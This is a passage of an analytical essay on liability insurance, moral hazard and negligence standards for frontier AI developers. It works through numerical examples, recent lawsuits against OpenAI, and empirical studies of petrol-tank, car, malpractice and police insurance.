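Shavell extends his example of the $1,000 precaution, which reduces the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. Under full cover the injurer skips the precaution, so the fair premium is $10,000. With only $60,000 of cover, the injurer would pay the other $40,000 itself. The precaution then saves it $1,200 on average, more than its cost, so the injurer takes it and the fair premium is $4,200. Shavell assumes that the injurer starts with $150,000 and values wealth by its square root, a common way to represent risk aversion. The partial policy is then worth about $1,800 more to the injurer than the full one. It is also better than no insurance, which is worth about the same as full cover.

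The insurer can charge the lower rate without observing the precaution because it can infer that someone with $40,000 at stake will take it. An insurer that relies on a retention therefore still needs to know roughly what precautions cost and how well they work.

### The retention in the worked example

Standard safety work reduces the chance of the $1,000m accident from 10% to 5%, so it lowers the developer's expected loss by 5% of whatever it retains. The work costs $20m, so a developer that is indifferent to risk will do it only if it retains more than $400m. The insurer can therefore sell just under $600m of cover without removing the incentive.

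The fair premium for that much cover is about $30m. The developer also spends $20m on safety work and pays an average of $20m a year towards accidents, so its total cost is $70m, compared with $100m under full cover. It saves $30m a year but accepts a 5% chance of a $400m bill. Shavell points out that some customers would find this risk too high and would rather pay for full cover and skip the precaution.

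A smaller retention would achieve nothing in this example. With a $10m deductible, standard work would save the developer only $0.5m a year.

Partial cover restores the efficient level of care here only because the developer has three levels to choose from. Shavell finds that when people can adjust their care gradually, they generally take some care but too little. If R is the retention, the developer increases its spending until −p′(x)R = 1, when another dollar saves it one dollar of its own expected loss. It would be efficient to continue until −p′(x)H = 1, where H is the whole harm. A developer that retains 40% of the loss stops once another dollar prevents less than $2.50 of expected harm.

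The developer also has to keep the retention. Suppose it bought $600m of cover for $30m and then insured the remaining $400m with a second company, which expected no safety work and charged $40m. The developer would again pay $70m, but it would bear no risk and do no safety work. The first insurer would lose $30m a year on average, because it had priced its policy for a careful customer. Parra and Winter rule this out by assuming that each customer holds one policy.

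The incentive to take care also depends on which part of the loss the developer keeps. Parra and Winter show that if care affects only whether an accident happens, the best policy has a deductible and pays everything above it. If care affects only how bad the accident is, the best policy pays small losses in full and leaves part of the large ones with the policyholder. A developer can take both kinds of care. Testing a model may prevent an accident, and being able to shut the model down quickly may limit the damage. Once the damage exceeds a deductible, the developer has no further financial reason to limit it.

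The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object to counting retention among insurers' tools against moral hazard. They argue, as Trout reports it, that deductibles and similar terms are just the absence of insurance. Trout accepts that they have a point but calls it misleading, because even a small deductible can change behavior disproportionately. People may respond sharply once a cost passes some threshold, and a small deterrent may be enough to stop customers from competing to cut corners. Part of his evidence is a review of the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, but that experiment tested how much medical care Americans used when they had to pay part of the cost, so it is weak support for a claim about companies' spending on safety.

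In the worked example, the threshold is a retention of $400m. A smaller retention has no effect, and with a larger one the incentive comes entirely from liability that the insurer declined to take on. Abraham and Schwarcz are therefore right about where the incentive comes from. The insurer protects the developer from the other $600m without discouraging safety work.

### When the developer cannot pay

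A retention can deter a developer only up to the amount the developer could pay. In Shavell's *The judgment proof problem*, an injurer with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000.

Suppose a developer has assets of $300m. Standard safety work lowers its own expected loss by 5% of $300m, or $15m, which is less than the $20m cost. The developer cannot lose more than it has, so it would not do the work at any retention, or even with no insurance. Trout mentions a small opposing effect that the economist Randolph Beard pointed out. Care costs slightly less for a firm that might go bankrupt, because in bankruptcy the money spent on safety would have gone to victims anyway. For this developer the effect is worth $1m a year, which is not enough to make the work worthwhile.

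Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence, because doing the work removes the firm's liability instead of only making it less likely. If courts require standard work and judge it correctly, the $300m developer does the work, because it can spend $20m and owe nothing rather than face an expected loss of $30m. The table compares developers of different sizes, assuming that those required to buy insurance can afford the premium. The two columns on full cover assume strict liability.

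| Developer's assets | No insurance, strict liability | No insurance, negligence | Full cover, care observed | Full cover, care hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150m | No work | No work | Standard work | No work |
| $300m | No work | Standard work | Standard work | No work |
| $500m | Standard work | Standard work | Standard work | No work |

A firm with few assets also has less reason to buy insurance. If the $300m developer bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Shavell finds that a risk-neutral firm in this position buys no cover. A risk-averse firm buys cover only if its assets exceed a critical level, which is higher when insurers can't observe care.

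Parra and Winter extend the argument to losses of varying size. Without moral hazard, a firm with limited liability insures fully against losses up to a certain size and buys no cover for larger ones. This gives developers another reason to leave catastrophes uninsured, even if insurers would cover them.

### Compulsory cover, bans and minimum assets

The state could require the developer to buy full cover. If the insurer observes care, standard work lowers the $300m developer's premium by $50m, so the developer spends the $20m on that work. Compulsory insurance then leads the developer to take care that liability alone could not induce.

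If care cannot be observed, the same law can make developers less careful. A developer with $500m would do the safety work without insurance, because the work would save it $25m a year, but it would stop under compulsory full cover. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200m that must buy a $1bn policy for its nuclear plant. The utility might decide against more frequent safety inspections or better training if these did not affect its premium. Without the policy, it would have $200m to lose, which might be enough to make it pay for these measures.

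Compulsory cover can weaken a firm's incentive to take care even when an accident would bankrupt the firm with or without it, because paying the premium leaves the firm with less to lose. In Shavell's example, a person with $200,000 faces a $1m liability and pays $30,000 for $500,000 of cover. An accident would still bankrupt this person, but they would lose $170,000 rather than $200,000.

This is why Shavell allows for a ban on liability insurance when injurers can't pay and insurers can't observe care. The economist Mattias Polborn argued that a ban could never improve welfare. In his model every accident does the same amount of harm, so a judgment-proof injurer that buys insurance buys enough to compensate the victim in full. Shavell replies that if harm varies, an injurer may buy enough cover for moderate accidents and still be unable to pay for the worst ones. Shavell's assumption seems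 to fit AI better, since AI could cause anything from a small financial loss to a catastrophe. But a ban would not make the $300m developer do the safety work.

A third policy is to let only firms with enough assets do the risky activity. In the worked example, a minimum of just over $400m would ensure standard work under strict liability, but it would also exclude a developer with $300m whose models might be worth far more to society than the harm they risked. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm.

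If insurers observe care, he finds that the best insurance requirement, which firms can also meet from their own assets, is better than the best minimum-asset rule. If insurers do not observe care, either rule can be better. In one of his examples, a precaution costing 2.49 reduces the chance of a loss of 100 from 15% to 10%. People with assets of 50 take the precaution but people with 20 do not, so a minimum-asset rule of 50 keeps out those who would not take care. An insurance requirement would have to exceed 86.66 to keep them out, and the wealthier people would then need so much cover that they would stop taking care too.

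Shavell's formal model is about individuals, some of whom cannot afford the premium for an activity that is worth doing. He expects this problem to matter less for firms, since they can borrow against future profits. Firms can also shield their assets from liability. Parra and Winter cite an American case in which a taxi company had put its cabs in separate corporations and deliberately given each one little capital. A developer could try something similar by releasing a risky model through a subsidiary with few assets, but this would fail if a court or a statute made the parent company liable.

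### What frontier developers have to lose

Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay $20bn in damages, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover. He found it extremely unlikely that this would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought many startups would probably go bankrupt, because much of their value was in algorithms and staff, which a court cannot easily turn into money for victims. Anthropic might be an exception if investors were willing to give it more money. He was unsure about OpenAI, whose investors might respond to a disaster by putting in more money or by trying to sell their shares.

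Anthropic has far more money now than when Trout put its annualized revenue at about $2bn. By Mowshowitz's account, it had roughly $131bn on hand in June 2026. A $20bn judgment would take only about 15% of that, and the company could easily afford a $400m retention.

Some of this money might not be available to victims. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800bn on computing. According to a Wall Street Journal report he quotes, its cloud agreements total around $450bn over seven to ten years, and most are noncancelable. An accident that also drove away customers could leave Anthropic owing its suppliers as well as its victims.

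On the other hand, a successful company that goes bankrupt may lose its future profits as well as its cash, and Trout criticizes the basic model for ignoring those profits. He concludes that other problems, such as the race for market share, distort developers' decisions at least as much as a shortage of assets does. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash against a major accident.

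Trout offers this as an intuition about two men. If it is right, it is also a problem for partial cover, because a retention works by giving the company more to lose and will do little good if the people in charge do not respond to that.

### Harms larger than any retention

The largest harms would exceed what even the richest startup could pay. Suppose an accident did $1,000bn of damage and Anthropic had about $131bn to lose. Counting only those assets, it would bear about 13% of the harm. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 on a precaution that prevented $7 of expected harm, because its own expected loss would fall by less than $1. Raising its retention above $131bn would not increase its incentive to take care.

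Trout reports that the legal scholar Gabriel Weil would prefer insurance that pays only after a developer has used up its own assets. The developer would still pay for losses up to the value of those assets, so this cover would hardly weaken its incentive to take care, apart from the effect of paying the premium. If the insurer observed the developer's care and set the premium accordingly, the cover would strengthen the incentive. But a developer would have little reason to buy this cover voluntarily, because it would be paying to insure losses that would otherwise fall on other people. The available cover would also be small compared with the harm. Even with $20bn of insurance on top of Anthropic's $131bn, victims or the government would bear about 85% of a $1,000bn loss.

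## What changes when nobody knows what the law requires?

Under a clear negligence rule, a careful developer never owes damages. Danzon traces the usual American test for negligence to a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under that test, a firm is negligent if the precaution it skipped would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. In the worked example, the test requires standard safety work but not the extra work, so a developer that does the standard work has no liability to insure.

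Companies and professionals buy liability insurance, although Shavell's result implies that nobody would. He accepts that the result fails if courts make mistakes about who was negligent.

### Why careful firms buy cover

A court may hold a careful defendant liable, or a careless one may escape liability because the court misjudges the case or the victim never sues. Danzon shows that either outcome creates demand for insurance. If courts require too much care, a doctor can insure against the claims for less than it costs to meet the standard. If careless doctors usually escape liability, a doctor can spend less by skipping the precaution and insuring against the occasional claim. Insurance benefits society in the first case but not in the second.

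Danzon thinks doctors bought insurance mainly because careless doctors so often escaped liability. Courts compare a doctor with the customary practice of the profession, so above-average doctors have little to fear from a mistaken finding of negligence. If mistaken findings were the only danger, many of these doctors would have gone without insurance, but they did not. Reviewers of Californian hospital records judged that about one admission in 126 involved an injury for which a court would probably find someone liable. Danzon estimates that at most one in five such injuries led to a claim and that fewer than half of those claims led to a payment.

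A careful company may also have to pay for an employee's lapse. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in April 2026, a woman alleges that OpenAI's automated safety system deactivated the account of a man who was stalking her, and that an employee restored it the next day. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reprints that part of her complaint. If her allegations are true, the safeguard worked and the employee overrode it. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation.

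Danzon does not accept lapses as a reason to insure. A properly set standard would account for the cost of preventing them, so a lapse that was too expensive to prevent would not be negligent. But a court that looked only at the reviewer's decision might find negligence even if the company had trained and supervised its staff as well as it should.

For some firms, meeting the legal standard costs more than the harm it prevents. *The Reasonable Person Negligence Standard and Liability Insurance* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2008) studies injurers who face different risks but whom courts hold to the same standard. Suppose a second developer has a less dangerous model, with a 1% chance of causing the $1,000m accident without safety work and a 0.5% chance with the standard work. The work would cost $20m and prevent $5m of expected harm. If courts require it of everyone, this developer can spend $20m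 to avoid liability, or skip the work and buy full cover for a fair premium of $10m. It buys the cover. Society is better off because the work would have cost four times as much as the harm it prevented. Bajtelsmit and Thistle conclude that the availability of insurance is socially desirable.

A developer may not know how dangerous its own model is. *Why people buy liability insurance under the rule of simple negligence* (2000) uses this kind of uncertainty to explain why people insure. In its account, the care the law requires depends on a person's own risk, which is uncertain.

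### Too much care or too little

An uncertain legal standard also changes how much care firms take. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) model firms that must choose their behaviour before they learn where a court will set the standard. The firms are indifferent to risk, so none takes extra care just to avoid risk. Calfee and Craswell returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

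Their argument can be restated in terms of care. Let q(x) be the chance that a court holds the developer liable for an accident after it has spent x on care. The developer then minimizes x + q(x)p(x)H. At the efficient level of care, another dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm, but the developer saves only q(x) of that dollar because it sometimes escapes liability. That encourages too little care. The same dollar also makes a court less likely to blame the developer for any accident that still happens, which is worth −q′(x)p(x)H. The developer spends more than the efficient amount if

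−q′(x)p(x)H > 1 − q(x),

and less if the inequality runs the other way.

Suppose courts find the developer liable for every accident if it did no safety work, for 80% of accidents if it did the standard work, and for 2% if it did the extra work.

| Safety work | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Chance of liability after an accident | Expected liability | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
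| None | $0 | 10% | 100% | $100m | $100m |
| Standard | $20m | 5% | 80% | $40m | $60m |
| Standard and extra | $50m | 3% | 2% | $0.6m | $50.6m |

The developer spends another $30m on the extra work, which reduces its expected liability by $39.4m but expected harm by only $20m. Victims now bear the other $19.4m of losses without compensation.

Danzon's hospital figures show how developers can instead do too little safety work. If a developer that did no safety work had to pay for only one accident in ten, its expected liability would be $10m, so it would not spend $20m on standard work even if that removed all its liability. Victims are perhaps more likely to sue over a $1,000m disaster than over a hospital injury, so this problem seems more likely with small, scattered harms such as bad advice from a chatbot.

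Firms can take too much care even when courts are unbiased. Calfee and Craswell give a case in which the possible standards are spread evenly around the efficient one and firms are still likely to exceed it. Economists often recommend dividing damages by the chance that the injurer has to pay. In the example, that would raise damages after standard work to $1,250m and make the extra work even more attractive. Calfee and Craswell find that when firms already take too much care, damages should be lower than the harm.

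They also find that firms never take too much care if damages cover only the additional harm caused by falling below the standard. Damages are hard to calculate that way when the accident might have happened anyway, and courts sometimes make a negligent firm pay for the whole loss.

*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that greater legal uncertainty hurts the firms themselves when larger violations are more likely to attract enforcement.

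### What insurance does to the distortion

A fair premium reflects expected damages, so the price of full cover depends on the rule that courts apply, even if the insurer can observe care.

| Rule | Premium, no work | Premium, standard work | Premium, standard and extra work | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100m | $50m | $30m | Standard work |
| Clear negligence rule | $100m | $0 | $0 | Standard work |
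| Uncertain negligence rule | $100m | $40m | $0.6m | Standard and extra work |

Under the uncertain rule, the insured developer does the extra work, just as it would without insurance. The insurer observes the developer's care perfectly and charges a fair premium, but that premium also reflects the court's mistakes.

If the insurer cannot observe care, full cover removes the incentive to take care under this rule too, and the premium is again $100m. An uninsured developer would spend $50.6m a year on average and face a $1,000m bill about once in 1,700 years. It would probably not pay almost twice as much to remove such a small risk unless a law or an important customer required full cover.

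Partial cover does better in this example. Suppose care is hidden and the developer retains $500m of the loss. Excluding the fixed premium, the developer's costs are $50m with no work, $40m with standard work and $50.3m with the extra work, so it does standard work. The same retention would produce standard work under strict liability or a clear negligence rule, so the insurer would not need to know which rule a court would apply. The retention affects the developer's choice in the same way as halving the damages, but victims who win in court still receive full compensation.

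The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because the fair premium of $20m would bring the developer's total cost to $60m, compared with $50.6m without insurance. It would also face a $500m bill in 4% of years. A law would have to require the policy, and lawmakers would need rough estimates of how safety work affects both accidents and verdicts.

Negligence suits can at least give insurers evidence about care. Lando points out in *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule* that a victim who must prove negligence has a reason to report what the injurer did, whereas a victim under strict liability may have none. In the stalking case, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to the plaintiff's lawyers. Such evidence comes only after someone has sued, but an insurer could use it to set the next premium.

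### Does court error justify a smaller retention?

Danzon argues that customers should generally pay a smaller share of each loss under liability insurance than under first-party insurance, which covers their own losses, such as damage to a house. This share, which she calls co-payment, reduces claims by making customers more careful. But if most claims are against doctors who were already careful, more care will prevent few of them, and co-payment will mainly expose doctors to the courts' mistakes.

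Ideally, a policy would cover only mistaken claims, and cover them in full. An insurer rarely has the information to do this, and Danzon notes that if it did, courts could use the same information to avoid the mistakes. Some doctor-owned insurers found a rough substitute. One had doctors on its board review claims, and it raised a colleague's premium by 10% for one "transgression" and 20% for two. Doctors paid no penalty if the reviewers thought a settlement merely compensated a badly injured patient.

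Danzon's other argument is that doctors may prefer fuller cover because it gives the insurer more reason to fight claims, and they can't easily tell how hard its lawyers are working. The same policy usually pays for both damages and the lawyers who contest them. An insurer that covers a fraction t of the damages stops spending on lawyers when another dollar saves less than 1/t dollars in damages. If it covers half, it stops when another dollar saves less than $2, although its customer would benefit from further spending until the saving fell to $1. Defence was a large part of the cost in Danzon's data. About 51% of malpractice claims that closed between 1975 and 1978 ended without payment, after an average of $3,075 in defence costs.

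Danzon's argument applies best to routine claims against AI developers. Suits over chatbots involve difficult questions of causation, which courts may well get wrong. But a frontier developer has its own lawyers and faces many similar suits, so it can judge an insurer's defence better than most doctors could. Danzon says that the more closely customers can monitor the defence, the more co-payment an insurer can use to encourage care.

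Her comparison with other industries also weakens the case for full cover. Lawyers, architects and accountants commonly had deductibles even though their policies also paid for legal defence, and machine-tool makers reported average deductibles of $80,000 for products liability in 1978. She suggests that doctors chose fuller cover partly because health insurers reimbursed ordinary malpractice premiums more readily than a doctor's own payments to victims. AI developers have no obvious equivalent to this reimbursement.

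The argument is weaker still for catastrophes. In the worked example, standard work halves the chance of the $1,000m accident, so co-payment could prevent a lot of harm. Danzon also warns that the policy that suits the customer may include less co-payment than is best for society, particularly when the victims do not know how the policy affects care. Strangers injured by a frontier model would have had no say in the developer's insurance.

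### The law at the end of 2026

Courts have decided very little about how careful an AI developer must be. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become obsessed with a chatbot. Lawyers disagree about what the court decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still an open question whether the chatbot was a product, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the ruling as holding that it was. The case settled before the court reached the merits.

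Products liability can be strict, meaning a developer can be liable even if it was careful. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's suicide, claiming both strict products liability and negligence. In the strict liability claim, they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). That argument concerns how the product performed, so OpenAI could lose it however thoroughly it had tested the model. The negligence claim would depend on how careful OpenAI had been.

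OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It blames his "misuse" and says he broke its terms of service, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The order did not decide whether OpenAI had been careless. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) still listed *Raine* among the suits facing the company in November.

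In another procedural ruling in April, a federal judge let *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* continue alongside a related state suit. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate blames ChatGPT for encouraging his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) quotes the judge as finding that the two suits raised different enough questions about the deaths.

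OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT is legally a product. It made that argument in October when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked for dismissal again in late November (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). Developers can also invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields online companies from liability for content that other people post. If either defence succeeded, a court might never consider how careful the developer had been.

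Even where negligence applies, nobody knows whose standard a chatbot company must meet. Plaintiffs in suits over a Canadian mass shooting want courts to hold OpenAI to a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. OpenAI rejects the comparison (Field 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). In another case, parents allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by planning their daughter's withdrawal from epilepsy medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

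The rulings in *Garcia*, *Raine* and *Lyons* do not establish how long a developer must test a model, who should do the testing, or which results should stop a release. Courts could take a standard from a statute or a technical standard, or they could look at what other developers do, as courts do with doctors. If courts followed industry custom, a developer's legal duty would depend on how careful its rivals were, and in a careless industry it could meet that duty with very little work.

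More cases are coming. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits. A single influential ruling could change an insurer's expected cost on every developer's policy at once. In the worked example, moving from a clear negligence rule to strict liability would raise the fair premium for a developer doing standard work from nothing to $50m a year, even though its model would be no more dangerous.

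## Do insured injurers take less care in practice?

In theory, full cover makes people less careful unless the premium depends on how careful they are. Comparing insured people with uninsured ones is a poor test of this, because those who buy insurance may already be more or less careful than those who don't. For example, banks in a Kansas deposit insurance scheme were more likely to fail than banks outside it, but the insurance may have made them reckless or the scheme may have attracted reckless banks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, use that example to explain why they instead studied petrol stations, where a change in the law made every owner in one state switch from flat-priced cover to cover priced by risk.

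### Petrol tanks in Michigan

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into drinking water. From 1988, American federal rules required owners to show that they could pay for leaks. They could buy private insurance of at least $1m per leak, or join a state fund where one existed. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each created a fund that paid to clean up the site and compensate other people. Owners typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its age or condition, and a petrol tax covered the rest. The funds were so cheap that almost every owner joined, both careful and careless.

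In the early 1990s, about 9% of Michigan's working gas stations had a leak each year, and a typical cleanup cost at least $60,000. A fair premium would therefore have been more than $5,000 a year per station, but the fee for an average station was about $280.

By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. In 1997, three insurers quoted between $825 and $1,350 a year for a station with three new fibreglass tanks. For three unprotected steel tanks from 1975, two of them quoted $3,800 and $5,610, and the third refused cover.

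These differences were large enough to affect owners' decisions. On one big insurer's price list, replacing three 25-year-old single-walled tanks saved about $3,300 in a year. Yin and colleagues estimate that replacing the tanks a year early cost the owner about $2,700, mainly in interest. An owner in the Illinois fund would have faced the same cost and saved nothing on insurance.

| State | Leaks per 100 stations a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 stations a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
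|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private cover from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until 1998 to protect old tanks against corrosion. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 stations than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years, saving about $400m in cleanup costs.

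About half of the extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. In Michigan, their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100, compared with 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. These Michigan stations also reduced the number of tanks they used by 16%, while the Illinois stations barely changed theirs. The other half came from leak-prone stations closing faster in Michigan than in Illinois, although the overall share of stations that closed was no larger. Risk-based premiums seem to have encouraged more care and removed some of the most dangerous activity.

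Private insurance may not have made Michigan's owners more careful. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had further to improve, and its owners may have been about to replace those tanks anyway. But the timing suggests that this doesn't explain the improvement, because Michigan's leak rate was higher than Illinois's every year until 1995 and lower in most years afterwards. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to avoid a higher premium. Yin and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it is unlikely because an owner who failed to report a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and buyers usually tested a site before paying for it.

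Michigan was the only state in the study that changed its system, and the margins of error allow for mistakes in the records but not for other events there that might have affected the results. Yin and colleagues say the best check would be to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds. Private policies also had deductibles of $5,000 or more. If the state fund left owners with less to pay, some of the improvement may have come from the deductible and not from the premium.

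The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it does not show that insured stations were safer than they would have been without insurance. It is plausible that small stations were, since a bad leak could cost more than the business was worth. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that insurance can produce the efficient amount of care even when fines do not because small firms can escape them by going bankrupt.

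### Compulsory car insurance

Car insurers can charge more after a crash or a traffic offence, but they traditionally saw little of how their customers drove. Car insurance therefore falls between Michigan's flat-fee fund and the private policies that replaced it.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, a period when most states made liability insurance compulsory. They used the new laws as an instrument, meaning that they looked only at the changes in insurance that the laws produced. Simply comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers would be misleading, because dangerous roads may affect who buys insurance.

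Cohen and Dehejia found that compulsory car insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. Each one-point fall in that share increased road deaths by about 2%, so a typical compulsory insurance law would raise deaths by nearly 5% by insuring more drivers. People might also drive more once they are insured (a change in activity level), but the result held when Cohen and Dehejia controlled for miles driven, so less careful driving seems to be at least part of the explanation.

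The estimated 2% rise in deaths for each one-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers is surprisingly large. The data on that share come from comparing injury claims for crashes that uninsured and insured drivers caused, so a one-point fall corresponds to a group of drivers who caused roughly 1% of injuries. If they also caused about 1% of deaths, they would have to become three times as deadly after buying insurance to raise total deaths by 2%. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that uninsured drivers are riskier to begin with, and if their crashes were unusually deadly, a smaller increase would be enough.

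The overall effect of the laws on deaths is also unclear. Cohen and Dehejia's main estimate is a statistically insignificant fall, but they find an insignificant rise when they look only at the years around each law's passage. If the laws reduced both the number of uninsured drivers and the number of deaths, using them as an instrument would imply that insurance saves lives, contrary to the 2% figure. The main estimate and the 2% figure may cover different years, since the data on uninsured drivers begin in 1976, but their disagreement suggests that the result is sensitive to the choice of years and controls. An earlier study by Derrig and others found no significant effect of compulsory insurance on death rates.

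Cohen and Dehejia suggest that the overall effect is weak because drivers who stay uninsured after the law changes are breaking it, and may drive more cautiously to avoid being caught. This would offset some of the carelessness of the newly insured. The explanation is possible, but it makes the moral hazard harder to verify, because the study observes total deaths in each state and not which drivers caused them.

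The drivers whose insurance changed were also unusual. They had chosen to go without cover, often because they had few assets to protect, so liability gave them less reason to be careful even before the law. They resemble a thinly funded AI startup more than Alphabet. Drivers also risk their own lives, which should limit how careless insurance makes them, while a developer's managers mostly do not face that risk.

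### No-fault laws

Under a no-fault law, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, whoever caused the crash. The injured can sue only if their losses pass a threshold. Sixteen American states had adopted such a system by 1975. These laws reduce liability itself, so researchers can use them to test whether liability affects driving.

Between 1982 and 1994, fatal accident rates were about 18% higher in states that kept ordinary liability than in no-fault states, according to figures from Knowledge at Wharton, although injuries were about 23% more common in no-fault states. The difference in fatal accidents may not be due to the liability rules, because the states with ordinary liability also had more speeding and drinking.

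Studies that tried to correct for such differences reached conflicting results. According to Cohen and Dehejia, Landes found in 1982 that no-fault laws increased deaths, but Zador and Lund repeated her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. Two other studies found no significant effect. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) analysed fatal accidents in every state from 1968 to 1994 and found more deaths under no-fault, after allowing for the possibility that accident rates had influenced which states adopted the laws. Studies of Quebec, Australia and New Zealand also found increases.

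American states that adopted no-fault rules also made insurance compulsory, and earlier studies did not separate the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia separated them by comparing no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but ordinary liability. They estimate that no-fault increased traffic deaths by about 6%, and the published version gives the same figure (Cohen and Dehejia 2004). Nationwide, that would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year. The estimated effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they looked only at the years around each law's passage, though they had far fewer observations.

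If the 6% figure is right, ordinary car insurance had not removed the incentive that liability creates. Limiting lawsuits would have made no difference to drivers with full cover and fixed premiums, because they already had no damages to fear. The insured drivers must still have had something to lose, such as a judgment above their policy limit or a higher premium after causing a crash.

However, most deaths would pass the threshold for a lawsuit, so the laws mainly removed liability for less serious crashes. They could have increased deaths only if drivers who worried less about minor accidents also had more fatal ones. This is plausible because the same bad habits cause both, but it makes the 6% figure a less direct test of liability than it might seem.

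No-fault lost popularity for other reasons. RAND concluded in 2010 that political support had faded because its premiums were higher than under ordinary liability, largely due to medical costs.

### Doctors and their records

Medical malpractice should be a good place to look for moral hazard. Insurance typically covers almost all of a doctor's liability, and premiums seldom depend on the individual doctor's record, so a doctor saves little money by taking extra care.

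But this uniformity makes the effect hard to measure. If almost every doctor has the same kind of cover, researchers have few doctors with a large retention for comparison. Danzon could not tell from the data how much more careful doctors would have been without insurance.

Her figures help explain why insurers would hesitate to base premiums on a doctor's claims record. They imply that insurers paid damages for fewer than one in ten negligent injuries, so a doctor who negligently injured one patient every year could expect to go ten years or more between payments. Meanwhile, a careful doctor might have to settle with a badly injured patient. An insurer that raised premiums after each payment would often punish the wrong doctor. The doctor-owned insurers that asked colleagues to review each claim had better evidence, but they needed experts who knew what good care looked like.

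### Police forces

American cities buy liability insurance against lawsuits over police conduct. In *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), a summary of his research, the law professor John Rappaport reports that these policies often cover punitive damages and even intentional acts such as assault, and that some have no deductible. He recognises that this could create serious moral hazard, but argues that insurers also have a reason to supervise the police forces they cover.

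Rappaport's 2017 study in the *Harvard Law Review* drew on about thirty interviews. Farella Braun + Martel's *Law Enforcement and Liability Insurance* (2026) quotes its finding that insurers cover a majority of American police agencies. Carrier Management (2016) reports that insurers offer training, pay for simulators in which officers practise, and threaten not to renew the policies of forces that do badly. That threat can be powerful because, as Brancaccio, Shin and Schroeder (2020) write in *Private insurance companies can play a powerful role in reforming police practices*, a city that can't get insurance for its police force can't have one.

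Insurers have little power over cities that can afford to go without insurance. Large cities tend to pay claims themselves, though they sometimes buy reinsurance against very large judgments. According to the LPE Project, about 30% of mid-sized cities buy insurance directly from commercial insurers, and others join risk pools, in which several cities share their losses.

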